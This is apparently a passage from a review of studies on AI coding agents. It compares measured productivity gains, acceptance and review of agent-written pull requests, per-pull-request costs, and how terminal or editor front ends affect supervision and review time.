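where *θ* measures how strongly that stage depends on code. With *θ* = 0.5, an illustrative value, twice as much code raises the next stage's output by 21%. An unlimited amount raises it by only 26%. In this model, anything that makes review more productive soon becomes worth more than writing code faster.

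More releases do not guarantee more use, either. The number of new apps rose in three of four app marketplaces and barely changed in the fourth, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of them.

### Why the results differ

| Study | Period | AI tools | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Becker and colleagues | February–June 2025 | mostly Cursor | time per task | 19% longer |
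| METR follow-up | from August 2025 | developers' choice | time per task | 18% or 4% shorter, both uncertain |
| Murphy-Hill and colleagues | January–April 2026 | Claude Code, Copilot CLI | merged pull requests | 24% more |
| He and colleagues | January 2024–April 2026 | Cursor, then Claude Code | pull requests per developer | 46% more |
| Demirer and colleagues | adoption in 2022 and 2025 | autocomplete and several agents | commits; releases | 180% more; 30% more |

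Better models are part of the explanation. Among developers who adopted Claude Code soon after its release, Demirer and colleagues found that commits rose sharply after Claude Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025. The studies also use different baselines. Microsoft's 24% is the gain from adding a terminal agent to the AI tools engineers already had, while He and colleagues compared developers with their own work before they used either of the company's tracked tools.

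Pull request counts and time per task measure different things. A 24% rise in pull requests would mean 19% less time on each only if hours and the type of work stayed the same, but people with agents take on different work, including changes they would previously have skipped. METR's trials avoid this problem by defining each task before randomly assigning whether the developer may use AI. However, the way people now use agents makes time harder to measure in these trials, because a developer who works on something else while an agent runs cannot easily say how long either task took.

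The incentives also differed. METR paid participants by the hour, so they gained nothing from producing more pull requests, whereas the company that He and colleagues studied had made the number of pull requests an official target. That number changed little when the company announced the target, which suggests that pressure alone did not produce the increase, though it may have encouraged people to use AI more.

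Current agents therefore probably produce a moderate gain in completed work, with larger gains for new code and for people who use agents heavily. The 180% figure measures coding activity, and a team is unlikely to ship software at that rate.

### Acceptance and review of agent-written changes

Maintainers often did not merge pull requests from early coding agents. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2025) collected 456,535 of these pull requests from GitHub up to June 2025. In popular projects, maintainers accepted agents' pull requests less often than people's, although they reviewed and merged those from Codex faster. One developer submitted 164 agent-written pull requests in three days, after submitting 176 without an agent in three years.

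The newer data from He and colleagues show almost the reverse. Pull requests that the company labelled as AI-written merged as often as others by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size, but took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge. They also drew 9% more comments from people but needed no more rounds of revision, so the delay probably came from reviewers rather than extra repairs. The company's staff were reviewing colleagues' work, while maintainers of public projects often review work by strangers, so better agents may explain only part of the change in acceptance.

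The larger effect was on the reviewers' workload. The company's total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while its pool of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer handled about twice as many. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. Automated reviews rose from about 19% to 84%.

The pattern in public projects is less clear. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined repositories from 224 organisations that develop AI. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests with no trace of AI, and the rate for those with traces was typically about 8 percentage points lower. The gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor, so a few very productive accounts may account for it.

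Developers also use AI to cope with review. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of respondents used it to understand pull requests or guide their review. This may save time, but it also gives them more to check, and 89% said they verified comments that AI had posted on the changes they were reviewing.

A team therefore has to count the time of everyone who handles the change. The author saves 30 minutes in the smooth `kernS` run, but the team saves nothing if a colleague needs 30 minutes more to understand the agent's unfamiliar fix than one the author wrote by hand. The author's lighter workload can still be mentally demanding, as Wu and colleagues found.

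### What the extra output costs

At the company with the doubling target, spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. Pull requests per developer rose about 1.7 times over the same months, so spending per pull request grew more than tenfold.

In April the company spent about $19 on Claude Code for each pull request, which is still cheap if the gain is real. If AI multiplied output by 1.46, about 14 of each developer's 44 monthly pull requests were extra, at a cost of about $61 each. At an assumed $100 an hour, $61 would pay for 37 minutes of a developer's time. With the lowest estimate of the gain, 14%, each extra pull request cost nearer $157. Neither figure includes the time developers spent on specification and review, which could easily cost more than Claude Code itself.

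Individual bills vary much more. Murphy-Hill and colleagues quote a Fortune report on a Meta employee who averaged 281 billion tokens in 30 days, which could have cost over $1.4 million at $5 per million tokens. The real cost was probably much lower because of discounts for cached text, but a company that rewards heavy use can still spend a lot without learning whether the work was worth it.

### What follows for front ends

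None of these trials and field studies varied the interface while keeping the agent the same. METR varied whether developers could use AI. He et al. treated the adoption of either Cursor or Claude Code as a single event. The small experiments described earlier varied what users could see, but they were too short and limited to measure the effect on ordinary work.

Two of the field studies compare products. At Microsoft, engineers merged 24.9% more pull requests in weeks when they used Copilot CLI and 11.4% more in weeks when they used Claude Code. Both tools run in a terminal, so the result doesn't show how terminals compare with editors. Murphy-Hill and colleagues suggest that engineers used the two for different tasks, or that Copilot CLI fitted the company's way of working better. Microsoft owns GitHub, which makes Copilot CLI, and the researchers work for Microsoft.

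Demirer and colleagues report results for different front ends. Commits rose by 199% among developers who adopted Claude Code, which people mostly use in a terminal, and by 43% among those who adopted Copilot's agent, which people mainly use in an editor. But the tools used different models and attracted different people, and the researchers say they cannot separate those effects. Claude Code did better than a Copilot product in this study but worse than one at Microsoft, which is a good reason not to treat either result as a ranking.

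The Microsoft results show that a terminal agent can increase output even where people already have AI in their editors. The terminal itself may not have caused the gain, because the new agents could also do more on their own. Habit matters too, since engineers who had used Copilot in an editor were more likely to try Copilot CLI but had 12% to 15% lower odds of continuing with it.

A front end has little effect on how long a task takes by hand, but it can change the time spent on supervision and review, and the chance of missing an error. The twelve-action `kernS` repair led to no approval requests in one default setup and twelve in another. Twelve requests take three minutes if the user is watching and answers each in 15 seconds, but 84 minutes if the user has turned to other work and each one takes seven minutes, which is far more than the agent saves. Grouping requests, or showing them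 where the user is already working, could therefore save more time than a faster model.

A better view of the changes could have a similar effect. If it halved the 15-minute review without letting more errors through, the smooth run would save 37.5 minutes instead of 30. But a front end that speeds up review by hiding detail could save as much time that day and then, a week later, lose the developer two hours. Pull request counts would not distinguish the two cases.

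Open systems make it fairly easy to test the interface's effect directly. Researchers could run one version of OpenCode with one model, randomly assign each task to a terminal or an editor, and record the time spent on specification, supervision, review and later repairs. Every developer would keep their agent, so the test would avoid the refusals that spoiled METR's follow-up. Researchers would also need to count colleagues' review time and track the code for some weeks after the merge.
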